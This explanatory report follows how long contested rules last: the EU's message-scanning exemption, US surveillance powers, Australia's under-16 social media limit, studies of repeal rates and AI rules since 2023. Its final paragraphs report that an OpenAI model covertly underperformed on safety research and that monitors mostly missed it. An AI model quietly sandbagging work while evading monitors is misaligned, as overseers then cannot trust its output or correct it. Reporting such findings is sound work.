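Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, which made agencies justify their existence at regular intervals. Many other American states copied it, but several later suspended their reviews, which took legislators a lot of time and closed few agencies.

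### The EU's temporary exemption for scanning messages

EU privacy rules generally forbid companies from inspecting private messages without users' consent. In December 2020 those rules began to cover messaging apps and webmail, which made it unclear whether several companies could legally keep scanning messages for child sexual abuse material. Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU. Over the next 18 weeks the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives companies' reports of such material, counted 58 per cent fewer reports from the EU.

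The EU responded in July 2021 with a three-year exemption, to give itself time to write permanent rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed those rules in 2022 and included scanning encrypted messages. According to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026), published by the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, both the European Parliament and, after years of talks, the member states rejected that part. Still without permanent rules, the EU extended the exemption in 2024.

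| | Vote in the European Parliament | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 537 for, 133 against | Exemption until 3 August 2024 |
| April 2024 | 469 for, 112 against | Extended to 3 April 2026 |
| 26 March 2026 | 228 for, 311 against, 92 abstaining | Exemption lapsed |
| July 2026 | 314 for rejecting it, 276 against rejecting it | Exemption back from 31 July 2026 to 3 April 2028 |

Two weeks before the March vote, members had backed a shorter extension, to August 2027, with a narrower scope, according to the European Parliament's press release *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The governments would not agree to it, so Parliament voted on the Commission's longer version and rejected it. The rejection therefore did not mean that most members wanted all scanning to stop. The exemption expired because the two sides could not agree, as the model predicts.

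It came back less than four months later because a different rule applied. At first reading, a text needs more votes for it than against it. The governments can then adopt their own version and send it back for a second reading, where it passes unless an absolute majority of all members, in this case 360, votes to reject it. Members voted 314 to 276 for rejection, but the text passed because opponents needed 360 votes, about 60 per cent of those taking part. Not voting therefore had the same effect as voting for the text, and 112 members did not vote.

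EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) describes how the text got that far. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups that campaigned against the exemption. By its account, Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, suggested that governments press on despite the March vote. Her centre-right group then used an urgency procedure to bypass the responsible committee and hold the vote at the last session before the summer, when many members are away.

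The procedure was lawful, and the high threshold at second reading helps end the process after Parliament and the governments have each considered the text once. But the rule also cancelled the effect of the expiry date. It shifted the burden of winning a majority from the supporters of scanning in March to the opponents in July, who needed a larger one.

Opponents did get the required 360 votes for two amendments that exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, and governments accepted both on 23 July. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) lists WhatsApp and Signal among the exempt apps. Other amendments had more votes for than against but fell short of 360. One, with 322 votes, would have limited scanning to specific suspects. Another, with 346, would have forbidden companies to search for grooming, in which an adult befriends a child online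 to abuse them.

Because of the exclusion, the exemption may also cover less over time even if its text does not change. Meta began encrypting personal chats on Messenger by default in late 2023, and the exemption stops covering each service that does the same.

### The case for scanning and the talks on permanent rules

The fall in reports in 2021 is strong evidence that scanning finds material that would otherwise go unreported, although a report is not the same as an arrest or a rescued child. *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), a briefing by the privacy news site anoni.net, collects other arguments from supporters of scanning. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection charity, says matching files against known abuse images works, is already in use and protects privacy. Spain's representative told other governments that a Spanish group had found more than 1,000 abuse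 videos on TikTok. The Commission says legal uncertainty keeps some companies from scanning throughout the EU.

The hardest question is how to find offenders whom nobody suspects. Parliament wants to allow searches only of specific users, with a judge's approval, and only for known images. Those searches would miss unsuspected offenders. Scanning every user can find them, but it means inspecting millions of innocent people's messages, and even a small error rate then produces many false accusations. If people sent a billion images a day and software wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would flag 10,000 innocent images daily. Matching known images produces far fewer errors than trying to recognise new images or grooming, which is why the two sides argue so much about scope.

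At least nine governments want companies to be allowed to search for all three. France and Hungary treat the detection of grooming as non-negotiable. The sixth round of talks, on 29 September, produced no agreement on private chats, according to Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026).

Ambassadors of the member states met on 2 December, and negotiators hope to finish on 8 December. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported on 2 December on a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the governments' side until the end of the year. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the rules on voluntary scanning, but the Irish proposal would drop the explicit protection of encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning, in which software checks messages on the user's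 own phone before encrypting them. Nearly 600 security and privacy researchers signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning before the ambassadors met, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, is one of the best-known opponents of the proposal.

The temporary exemption affects how hard each side bargains, because companies can keep scanning until April 2028 even if the talks fail. Governments that want scanning therefore lose little by waiting. *Chat Control* (Alexandersson, 2026), a post on a Swedish campaign blog, cites an unnamed source in Brussels who says governments have discussed giving up on the wider law if they can make the present arrangement permanent. The report is unconfirmed, but temporary measures often become lasting ones this way. By 2028 the three-year exemption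 will have been law for most of seven years.

### Two American surveillance powers with expiry dates

Congress attached expiry dates to several of the surveillance powers it created after the 11 September 2001 attacks. One of them, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, let the FBI obtain business records with a secret court order. The National Security Agency used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, as Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed in 2013. A federal privacy board reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 but kept Section 215, whose expiry date it postponed several times.

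The Section 215 power finally lapsed in March 2020. A few days earlier, the House had voted 278 to 136 to renew it, but the Senate did not pass a different version until May, by 80 to 16. President Trump then threatened a veto, House leaders dropped the bill, and Congress did not revive the power. Without an expiry date, the same disagreement would have left Section 215 in force.

Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let US intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners, and the FBI can search for these without a warrant. Congress renewed the power in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

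Congress failed to renew the FISA surveillance power in 2026, and it expired on 12 June. Trump had wanted an 18-month extension before the 20 April deadline, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Leaves Contentious Spy Law on the Brink of Expiration* (2026), but Congress passed two short extensions instead. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that a procedural vote failed in the Senate in early June, when seven Republicans joined the Democrats. An extension then failed in the House. A separate fight over who should temporarily run the intelligence agencies contributed to the failure, according to DiMolfetta's *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (2026).

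Surveillance continued anyway because court approvals already issued stay valid until their own expiry dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants a warrant requirement, reports in *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) that the surveillance court had approved another year of collection on 17 March. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk fines of $250,000 a day. When Yahoo refused during a similar gap in 2008, the court ordered it to comply.

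The real deadline is therefore March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, of which there were an estimated 349,823 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), another anoni.net briefing. The heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress in November to restore the power. Some supporters want to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes, before the new Congress meets in January. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) argues that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the power. By 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include it in the bill.

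These two powers had very different defenders. The agency had stopped collecting phone records under Section 215 before it lapsed. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702 (McDaniel 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). That figure measures how much officials use the power, but not how much they would lose if they needed warrants to search Americans' messages.

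Better evidence has not settled the argument over Section 702 either. Congress made 56 changes to the law in 2024, but CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026) reports that supporters and critics cannot agree on how to interpret the numbers that followed. The FBI's searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, and nobody had said beforehand what number would be low enough.

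### Australia's limit on social media for under-16s

The Australian Parliament passed its law in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced it. Since 10 December 2025, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, YouTube and other large platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from having accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. The law does not punish children or parents.

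Courtney Barnes and colleagues at the University of Newcastle in Australia questioned 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the law took effect and again three months afterwards, and published the results in the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ). These are the main findings, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026):

| | Result after three months |
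|---|---|
| Under-16s still using restricted platforms | More than 85% |
| Adolescents who had met an age check | About two-thirds |
| Used a fake account | 15 to 19% |
| Used someone else's account | 9 to 29% |
| Used private browsing to get around the limit | Up to 11% |
| Daily use, ages 12 to 13 | Stable |
| Daily use, ages 14 to 15 | Slightly lower |
| Daily use, over 16 | Higher |

The older teenagers are a rough comparison group because the law did not restrict them. Their use rose while use among 14- and 15-year-olds fell slightly, so the law may have had a small effect on the group just below the limit. But a sample of 408, divided into three age groups, can easily miss a modest change or show one by chance. The adolescents also reported their own use, and some may have hidden it once it broke a rule, which would make the law look more effective than it was.

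The government's internet regulator, eSafety, published a study on 31 July. It found that more than eight in ten teenagers were still using social media after three months, and that most children aged 10 to 15 used it as often in March as they had before the law. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) adds that parents had become less aware of what their children were doing online, which suggests that the law pushed some use out of parents' sight. Holt (2026) reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that the regulator did not find one feared side effect, a significant change in children's use of AI chatbots.

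### How a weak result became an argument for enforcement

The regulator blamed the companies, saying they had failed to introduce effective age checks. Luke Wolfenden, one of the Newcastle researchers, also said that the law's effect would probably depend on how strictly and consistently platforms checked ages.

The evidence partly supports this reading. A third of the adolescents had met no age check at all, and many of the rest only had to state their age or submit a photo. When companies barely apply a law, we learn little about what it would do if they applied it properly. But better checks would not stop a child from using a parent's or friend's account, as many Chinese minors did to get around the gaming limits.

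The regulator also enforces the law, so blaming the companies spares it from asking whether the law itself is at fault. The government compared the limit to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is fair on compliance, since many teenagers drink illegally and few people conclude that the drinking age is useless. But researchers have judged drinking ages by their effect on harm. When American states raised theirs to 21, fewer young people died on the roads. The equivalent test for Australia would be whether children are sleeping better or are less depressed, and neither early study reported on this.

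Stricter enforcement could therefore succeed and still leave the question open, as happened with China's gaming limits.

There are also good reasons to wait before judging the law. The Newcastle team acknowledged that its full impact may take years to appear. Teenagers who already have accounts and friends on a platform have the most to lose by leaving it, while a child who is nine today may never join if few classmates do. An early survey mostly measures the teenagers whose behavior the law is least likely to change. But a law's effect can also fade with time, as the small effect of South Korea's gaming curfew did within a few years. If no date is set for judging the law, its supporters can defend it indefinitely by saying it is too early to tell.

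Other governments did not wait, and by late June 2026 Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Turkey had all moved towards similar laws. Each may have had its own reasons, but the pattern resembles Kuran and Sunstein's cascade, in which people treat the choices of others as evidence. The spread of these laws also makes them harder to repeal, because age-checking firms gain customers in every country that adopts a limit, and a government that repeals its law will have to explain why its neighbours keep theirs. But countries that start in different years and enforce their laws differently will give researchers much better comparisons than Australia alone.

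### Who must act, and what counts as failure

An expiry date or an evaluation does little unless something happens when the date or the result arrives. What matters most is what happens if nobody acts:

| Measure | If nobody acts | Who needs a majority | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU exemption at its expiry in April 2026 | It ends | Supporters | Lapsed for almost four months |
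| EU exemption at second reading | It returns | Opponents, with 360 votes | In force until April 2028 |
| Section 215 | It ends | Supporters in both chambers | Lapsed since 2020 |
| Section 702 | The law ends, but approved surveillance continues for up to a year | Supporters in both chambers | Lapsed; collection continues |
| Australia's age limit | It stays | Opponents, who need a new law | In force |

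All three measures in the table that had an end date lapsed, at least for a time, whereas evidence alone did not end DARE or the crack penalties. But renewal depends mostly on how well organised a measure's supporters are. Officials who depend on Section 702 can try to attach its renewal to a defence bill, and the parties that backed message scanning found a procedure that favoured them. A useful law without such supporters could lapse because of an unrelated dispute. While a law is in force, uncertainty about its renewal discourages companies from building their business around a bad rule, but it also discourages them from investing in a good one, which is the Commission's complaint about message scanning.

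The Australian law does not say which evaluation results would count as failure, so although the studies produced clear numbers, each side could interpret them to support the view it already held. Researchers often avoid this problem by deciding in advance how large an effect would matter, as Zendle and colleagues did in their study of Chinese gaming.

A legislature could do the same. The Australian law could have been set to lapse after four years unless the share of under-16s with accounts had fallen by half or Parliament voted to keep it. Politicians might choose an easy target, and companies or regulators could find ways to meet it on paper. Some benefits, such as better mental health, are also hard to attribute to one law. But even a crude target would shift the burden of proof to the law's supporters, who would have to defend it in public if it missed the target.

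The EU exemption comes closer to this than the Australian law does, because it has both an evaluation and an expiry date. From 1 February 2027 companies must publish how many items their scanning flags and how often it is wrong, and the Commission must deliver its evaluation in February 2028, two months before the exemption expires (Alexandersson (2026), in *Chat Control 2*). But the 2021 rules only require companies to keep errors as low as possible and set no error rate at which scanning must stop. Two months is also very little time to write a replacement, when talks on the permanent rules have already taken more than four years. And if negotiators reach a deal on 8 December, they will have settled those rules before the companies publish their figures.

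## How long policies last

The crack penalties and the EU's message-scanning exemption show how particular rules survived or ended, but not how often rules in general survive. A few economists and political scientists have tried to measure this by following hundreds of referendums, laws, agencies and presidential orders over decades. They did not set out to study moral panics, but their results are a baseline for judging how long panic laws last.

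### Measuring the risk of repeal

Most of these researchers use the hazard rate, which is the chance that a policy still in force will end within the next year. Suppose a legislature passes 100 laws, then repeals ten in the first year and nine in the second. The hazard rate is 10 per cent in both years, because only 90 laws were left at the start of the second.

The risk of repeal can change as a policy gets older, which matters a lot over long periods. A law with a steady 2 per cent risk of repeal each year has a 55 per cent chance of lasting 30 years and a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. Another law might have a 10 per cent risk in each of its first ten years and 0.5 per cent a year after that. It would have a 32 per cent chance of lasting 30 years, but a 22 per cent chance of lasting a century.

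Hazard rate estimates also include policies that have not ended yet. A law in force for 12 years counts as 12 years of survival, even though nobody knows when it will end. Averaging only the lifespans of laws that have ended would make laws look shorter-lived than they are.

### Referendums that nearly went the other way

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tracked more than 800 state policies that American voters narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900 (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Persistence in policy*, 2023). He used only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, which is usually 50 per cent. Comparing all approved policies with all rejected ones would be misleading, because popular policies are more likely both to pass and to last.

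A proposal that won 50.5 per cent of the vote had almost the same support as one that won 49.5 per cent, and bad weather on election day could have swapped their results. Proposals that barely passed should be alike on average to those that barely failed in everything except the result. If the two groups differ decades later, the vote is probably the cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design because they look for a jump in the outcome at the cutoff.

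On the day of the vote, every narrowly approved policy becomes law and no narrowly rejected one does, so the gap between the two groups is 100 percentage points. Freitas-Groff estimates that the gap was still more than 40 points after 20, 40 and 100 years. After a century, just under 80 per cent of the narrowly approved policies were in place, compared with just under 40 per cent of the narrowly rejected ones. The gap narrowed fastest in the first few years or decades, when many rejected proposals passed on a later attempt, and much more slowly after that.

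The 100-year figure can only come from votes held before the mid-1920s, so it may not describe laws passed today. But trivial laws that nobody bothers to repeal do not seem to explain the pattern. Neither Freitas-Groff's five-point rating of each policy's importance nor official forecasts of its cost predicted how long the effect lasted. Leaving out laws that had become obsolete made the effect larger.

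These figures also give a rough estimate of how often a state has a policy its voters would not choose. In about 40 per cent of the close referendums, whether the policy is in force a century later depends on which side narrowly won. If voters' present views do not depend on that old result, the side they now oppose will have won about half of those votes. So roughly 20 per cent of the policies would be out of line with what voters now want, either because an unwanted law stayed or a wanted one never passed. Only the unwanted laws that stayed count as lock-in.

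Freitas-Groff gives the example of Oregon, which has an income tax, and neighbouring Washington, which has no general one, apparently because of choices made nearly a century ago. Washington's voters did approve an income tax in 1932, but a court struck it down. They then rejected new proposals in 1944, 1973 and 2010, with 64 per cent voting against in 2010, according to Ballotpedia. Opponents of a recent income tax bill still cited the old court ruling. The old decision mattered, but voters also declined several chances to reverse it.

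### What carries over to ordinary laws

Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of congressional bills and foreign referendums. But bills that fail in Congress often pass later in a weaker form, as do failed tax proposals. Voters in a referendum must accept or reject a fixed text, while legislators can bargain over numbers, as they did in reaching the 18-to-1 cocaine ratio. Losing a vote in a legislature is therefore probably less final than losing a referendum.

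Campaigners can also revise a referendum proposal before trying again, but they don't seem to do it in any consistent way. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023), a study of local votes on land preservation, found no systematic changes in approach among municipalities that lost their first vote, although voters seemed to respond well to the changes some did make.

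The design covers only close votes, which is a bigger problem for panic laws. Congress passed the 1986 drug act, for example, almost unanimously. Freitas-Groff simulated policies with more than 55 per cent support and found that the effect of passing them was about a quarter smaller after a century, because popular proposals tend to pass eventually anyway. That reasoning works for policies with steady support. But a law that is popular only because of a temporary alarm might never pass once the alarm is over, so passing it at the peak could matter more.

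Laws made by referendum may also be unusually hard to change. California's legislature generally needs voters' approval to amend a law that voters proposed and passed. Regulations are much easier to change, because the agency that issued them can rewrite them. Freitas-Groff's data do not cover regulations.

### Fading attention and organised defenders

Stanford IRISS's *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a summary of his dissertation, attributes the persistence to changes in political interest over time. A proposal usually reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then falls back towards its normal level, and the few people who might reopen the question turn to something else. A law stays in place, or a failed proposal stays rejected, mainly because nobody brings it up again.

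Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters change their minds in response to a policy or that policies build their own support over time. This seems to conflict with policy feedback, in which a law creates jobs and budgets that people then defend. Such feedback helped to keep drug laws in place. Rejected proposals are even harder to explain this way. Most were still not law a century later, although they never created any jobs or budgets to defend. Businesses that a rejected law would have regulated can still campaign against it, but they could do that before the vote too.

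The two accounts are easier to reconcile if ending a law takes two steps. Someone has to make a serious attempt, and the attempt has to succeed. Attention mostly affects whether anyone makes a serious attempt, and organised defenders mostly affect whether it succeeds. The hazard rate is then the chance of a serious attempt in a given year multiplied by its chance of success.

Suppose opponents succeed in half their attempts, or in a quarter of them if the law has strong defenders. These are the chances that the law is still in force after 30 years:

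| | No organised defenders | Strong defenders |
|---|---|---|
| A serious attempt every 50 years, on average | 74% | 86% |
| A serious attempt every 5 years, on average | 4% | 21% |

A law that opponents often challenge is five times as likely to survive if it has defenders, but defenders make little difference to a law that most people have forgotten. Defenders mattered for police grants because Congress cut the grants in 2008, and police groups then won them back. An average over hundreds of state policies could easily hide this effect, because nobody attacks most of those policies.

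Evidence from four federal agencies fits this. *Policy Networks*, a 2012 article on agencies that Congress tried to close in the 1980s and 1990s, argues that the National Endowment for the Arts survived because it had an active network of supporters. The Civil Aeronautics Board, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Office of Technology Assessment closed. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and all four agencies had already reached the second step.

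### When Congress repeals its own laws

Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, counted 89 major laws that Congress repealed between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. No government publication lists repeals, so they built their own list from old newspapers and reference books.

The repeals came in bursts. They were most likely when the majority party was united and had just returned to power after a long time in the minority, and each condition strengthened the effect of the other. For the Republicans, who took both chambers in 1995 after decades largely out of power, the researchers' model implies that a typical increase in party unity (one standard deviation) would have raised the probability of repeal by 208 per cent. For a party that had controlled both chambers for the previous ten years, greater unity made no difference.

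Krehbiel's gridlock interval also helped to explain when repeals happened, because they became more likely when elections moved the pivotal legislators. According to Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, Congress was especially likely to repeal taxes, and to repeal wartime measures soon after the war ended. Wartime measures and panic laws both respond to an emergency, but a panic fades without a recognised end like a war's, so legislators have no obvious moment to reconsider.

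The political scientist Jordan Ragusa reports in *Undoing Past Policies* that a law is most likely to be repealed within ten years of passing, and that the probability then drops sharply. Ragusa and Birkhead compared five kinds of bill over 60 years and found that repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber. Ragusa's explanation is that a repeal can only restore the earlier policy, so its supporters have little to trade, whereas the sponsors of a new law can include something for everyone whose vote they need.

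Ragusa found little sign that Congress repeals laws because they work badly. Members say they are fixing defective laws, but party unity and a long period out of power predicted repeals much better than a law's defects did. If that is right, evidence against a law will rarely be enough to end it, just as the Sentencing Commission's reports on crack were not enough.

Ragusa thinks laws become harder to repeal with age, because interest groups form around them. But the average yearly risk of repeal can also fall without any law becoming more secure. Suppose Congress passes 50 fragile laws, each with a 20 per cent risk of repeal every year, and 50 sturdy ones with a 1 per cent risk. The average risk starts at 10.5 per cent. After ten years it has fallen to 3 per cent, because Congress has repealed about 45 of the 50 fragile laws. A law's long survival is therefore good evidence that it will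 last, but weak evidence that it has become harder to repeal.

The ten-year window also has prominent exceptions. Ragusa's three examples of major repeals from the late 1990s all involved laws much older than that. The national speed limit had lasted 21 years and the main federal cash benefit for poor families 61 years. The Glass-Steagall restrictions on banks had lasted 66 years when Congress repealed part of them.

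At the start of the 2025 Congress, Ragusa thought two recent laws with strong business support had a good chance of surviving. One subsidised clean energy and the other computer chip factories. Both are still law, but in July 2025 Congress ended or shortened many of the clean energy tax credits and made the tax credit for chip factories more generous. Ragusa had warned that Congress can effectively undo a law by amending it, and a count of formal repeals would miss the cuts to the energy credits.

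### Agencies, presidential orders and regulations

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had closed by the end of that period. Lewis gives this as 62 per cent, but the correct figure is 59 per cent, as reported in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The data cover 6,550 years of agency life, so agencies closed at an average rate of about 3.8 per cent a year. At that rate, half of all new agencies would be gone in 18 years.

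An agency's hazard rate for closure rose by about 67 per cent under a president from a different party than the president in office when it began. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action. If one party created an agency while it controlled the whole government, the risk of closure more than tripled once the other party gained the same control.

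These figures overstate how often policies end, because Congress usually moves a closed agency's work elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a new board to carry out its remaining functions. Peters and Hogwood found the same pattern of replacement in earlier decades.

*Political Learning from Rare Events*, by Carpenter and Lewis, covers the same period and finds that an agency's risk of being closed also depends on its age. The risk is low for a short time, then rises, and then falls, so most agencies that survive the dangerous years are fairly safe. Carpenter and Lewis argue that politicians close an agency only after they have had time to learn about it.

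Executive orders are easier to undo than laws, because a president can revoke a predecessor's orders with a signature. *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017) examined why some orders last longer than others. Later researchers extended the records to nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021, and found that presidents had never revoked about 74 per cent. The average risk that an order would be revoked during the next full presidential term was 11 per cent, and it was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party.

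Many of the surviving orders probably no longer do anything. In 1986 President Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once. The White House described them as obsolete or inactive, and they make up nearly a quarter of the revocations in Thrower's data. Whether a policy has been revoked therefore doesn't show whether it still has any effect.

Orders that moved, sold or set aside government property or staff were revoked less often than the rest, at 21 per cent compared with 30 per cent. The usual reason is that revoking an order cannot undo what has already happened. In 2015 President Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles and some other surplus military equipment from local police. President Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the Defense Department had already destroyed most of what it collected, and the amount of military equipment held by police did not generally rise. Ending the export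 limits on encryption likewise did not remove their results.

Regulations are especially at risk just after a change of government. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel recent regulations by simple majorities, without a filibuster. A new Congress can use it against an outgoing president's last rules without fearing that president's veto, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Congress Reviewed*. *Half of 2025's public laws are Biden rule killers*, from the free-market think tank CEI, counts one successful use before 2017, 16 in 2017 and 2018, three under President Biden, and 16 more in 2025 at the time of the count, out of 31 laws enacted that year. An agency cannot reissue a cancelled rule in substantially the same form unless Congress authorises it, so cancellations also tend to last.

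The main counts are hard to compare, because each study measured something different:

| What researchers followed | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State policies that narrowly passed a referendum | Since 1900 | Just under 80% in place after 100 years |
| State policies that narrowly failed | Since 1900 | Just under 40% in place after 100 years |
| Major federal laws | 1877 to 2012 | 89 repeals |
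| Federal agencies | Created 1946 to 1997 | 59% closed by the end of 1997 |
| Executive orders | 1937 to January 2021 | About 26% revoked |

### Whether panic laws last longer than others

Two of Freitas-Groff's findings bear on panics. Referendum results had less lasting effect when the policy affected more people, and when the subject had received more news coverage before the campaign. If people go on caring about a subject, someone is more likely to try to repeal a law that passed or revive one that failed. The differences were not large, but they are evidence against the idea that the most talked-about laws are the most permanent.

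On Freitas-Groff's explanation, how long a panic law lasts should depend on the level to which attention returns after the panic. He measured coverage before the election campaign, which is closer to a subject's usual level of interest than to its peak, so the enormous coverage during a panic doesn't imply that the law will be shorter-lived than an ordinary one. Nobody would revisit a panic law about something few people normally think about, but people would keep complaining about one that concerned something millions of them do every week.

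Some laws from past alarms fit this prediction. Alcohol prohibition and South Korea's gaming curfew restricted large numbers of people and lasted 13 and 10 years respectively. The cannabis ban of 1937 and the crack penalties affected far fewer people at first and have lasted longer. But the cannabis ban stayed in place after millions of people had started using the drug, so the number of people affected is not the only influence.

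Ragusa and Birkhead's results suggest that panic laws last longer when they passed almost unanimously. They attribute repeals to contests between the parties, in which a new majority undoes what its rivals did. When both parties voted for a law, neither can campaign against it as the other side's mistake. Neither party promised to repeal the 1986 drug penalties, whereas Republicans promised for years to repeal President Obama's health insurance law, and in 2017 they reduced one of its central penalties to zero.

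Panic laws probably last longer than ordinary laws if they punish a small, unpopular group and passed with support from nearly everyone in the legislature. Panic laws that restrict something many people do, or that one party opposed from the start, probably last no longer than ordinary ones. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction.

### Why famous cases give a misleading answer

Well-known panic laws are a biased sample, because survival helps make a law well known. Historians and campaigners take an interest in a law that courts still apply after 40 years, but hardly anyone notices one that a state legislature passed in a hurry and quietly repealed three years later. Because of this selection bias, counting how many well-known panic laws survive would not settle how long panic laws usually last.

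Research on federal agencies shows how large the error can be. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman reported that only about 15 per cent of the agencies operating in 1923 had disappeared by 1973, which encouraged the belief that agencies never die. As Lewis points out, those agencies had already survived their early years. Kaufman also left out every agency that began after 1923 and closed before 1973. Selection may not explain the whole gap between Kaufman's 15 per cent and Lewis's 59 per cent, because Kaufman covered only executive departments, whose agencies may be more durable than others.

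The same thing could happen with panic laws. Suppose 100 of them each face a 10 per cent risk of repeal every year for ten years and 1 per cent a year after that. About 35 survive the first decade, and about 29 last 30 years. A historian who only notices the laws that survived the first decade will find that 82 per cent of them last another 20 years. The historian may conclude that panic laws are nearly permanent, although about 71 of the original 100 were repealed within 30 years.

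The bias can also favour laws that did not last. The Decency Act is famous because the Supreme Court struck it down, and alcohol prohibition is famous partly because it ended. The cases most likely to be missing are laws that legislatures repealed or let lapse early, without a landmark ruling or a national campaign.

A fair test would need to cover every law that a particular legislature passed during a burst of alarm, whether or not it lasted. Researchers would have to choose the laws using only what was visible at the time, such as a jump in news coverage, a short interval between the first bill and the final vote, or a lack of hearings. If they used hindsight, they would include the alarms that proved exaggerated and leave out those that proved justified. They would also need to track similar laws that the same legislature passed in calmer years, and record amendments and court rulings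 as well as repeals.

Nobody appears to have compiled such a list. Ragusa and Birkhead's list contains only laws that Congress repealed, so it cannot show what share survived. Freitas-Groff's includes both proposals that passed and proposals that failed, but it does not record which votes took place during a panic. Someone could add that information from old newspapers, which Ragusa and Birkhead used to find repeals.

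## Which AI rules have been kept, cut back or added since 2023

Governments have written most of their AI rules since 2023, so researchers can follow them from the start, including the ones that have already disappeared. They will find it harder to judge whether a moral panic produced these rules, because people disagree about whether the alarm over AI is out of proportion to the danger.

### Whether the alarm is a moral panic

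In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Dickinson (2026) describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it. His examples include a Brooklyn newspaper's 1899 warning of a "brain-rot contagion" spread by magazines. He argues that legislators rarely need to write new laws for AI, because general laws on fraud, negligence and contracts already cover most of what could go wrong, and judges can adapt them case by case.

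New statutes, by contrast, require legislators to guess how the technology will develop. Dickinson expects the largest companies to shape the resulting rules, officials to enforce them selectively, and agencies to struggle to update them. The public also blames regulators for harm they allow but rarely for benefits they delay, so regulators become too cautious.

Dickinson's history supports this case less well than it seems to. The Catholic Church feared that printing would weaken its authority, and printing did help Martin Luther to weaken it, although the Church's censorship was still harmful. Most of the other examples are alarms that look foolish now, so they have the same selection bias as Orben's. Courts mostly act after the harm is done, which is little use against a catastrophe. Dickinson accepts that new laws are sometimes sensible, and the risk of an irreversible disaster is probably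 the best reason for one.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, agree that there is a panic but call it inverted. In Cohen's account, people with authority denounce a group with little power. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that in this case the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic warn that their own products could destroy humanity. The warning advertises the products as powerful, draws attention away from pollution, surveillance and lost jobs, and can justify compliance rules that large companies can afford more easily than small ones.

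The companies have this motive, but that doesn't make the warnings false, and some of the researchers who issue them have no AI products to sell. The theory only partly fits the history of AI rules. Anthropic endorsed a California law that mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans, but companies fought several costlier rules, and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged one of them in court.

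Independent evaluators provide some evidence that the concern is proportionate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, used internal company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration, whereas the advertising theory predicts that the company would overstate it.

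OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so, and that its monitors mostly missed this. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by more than 100 experts and backed by some 30 governments, noted that several companies added safeguards in 2025. The companies' tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons.

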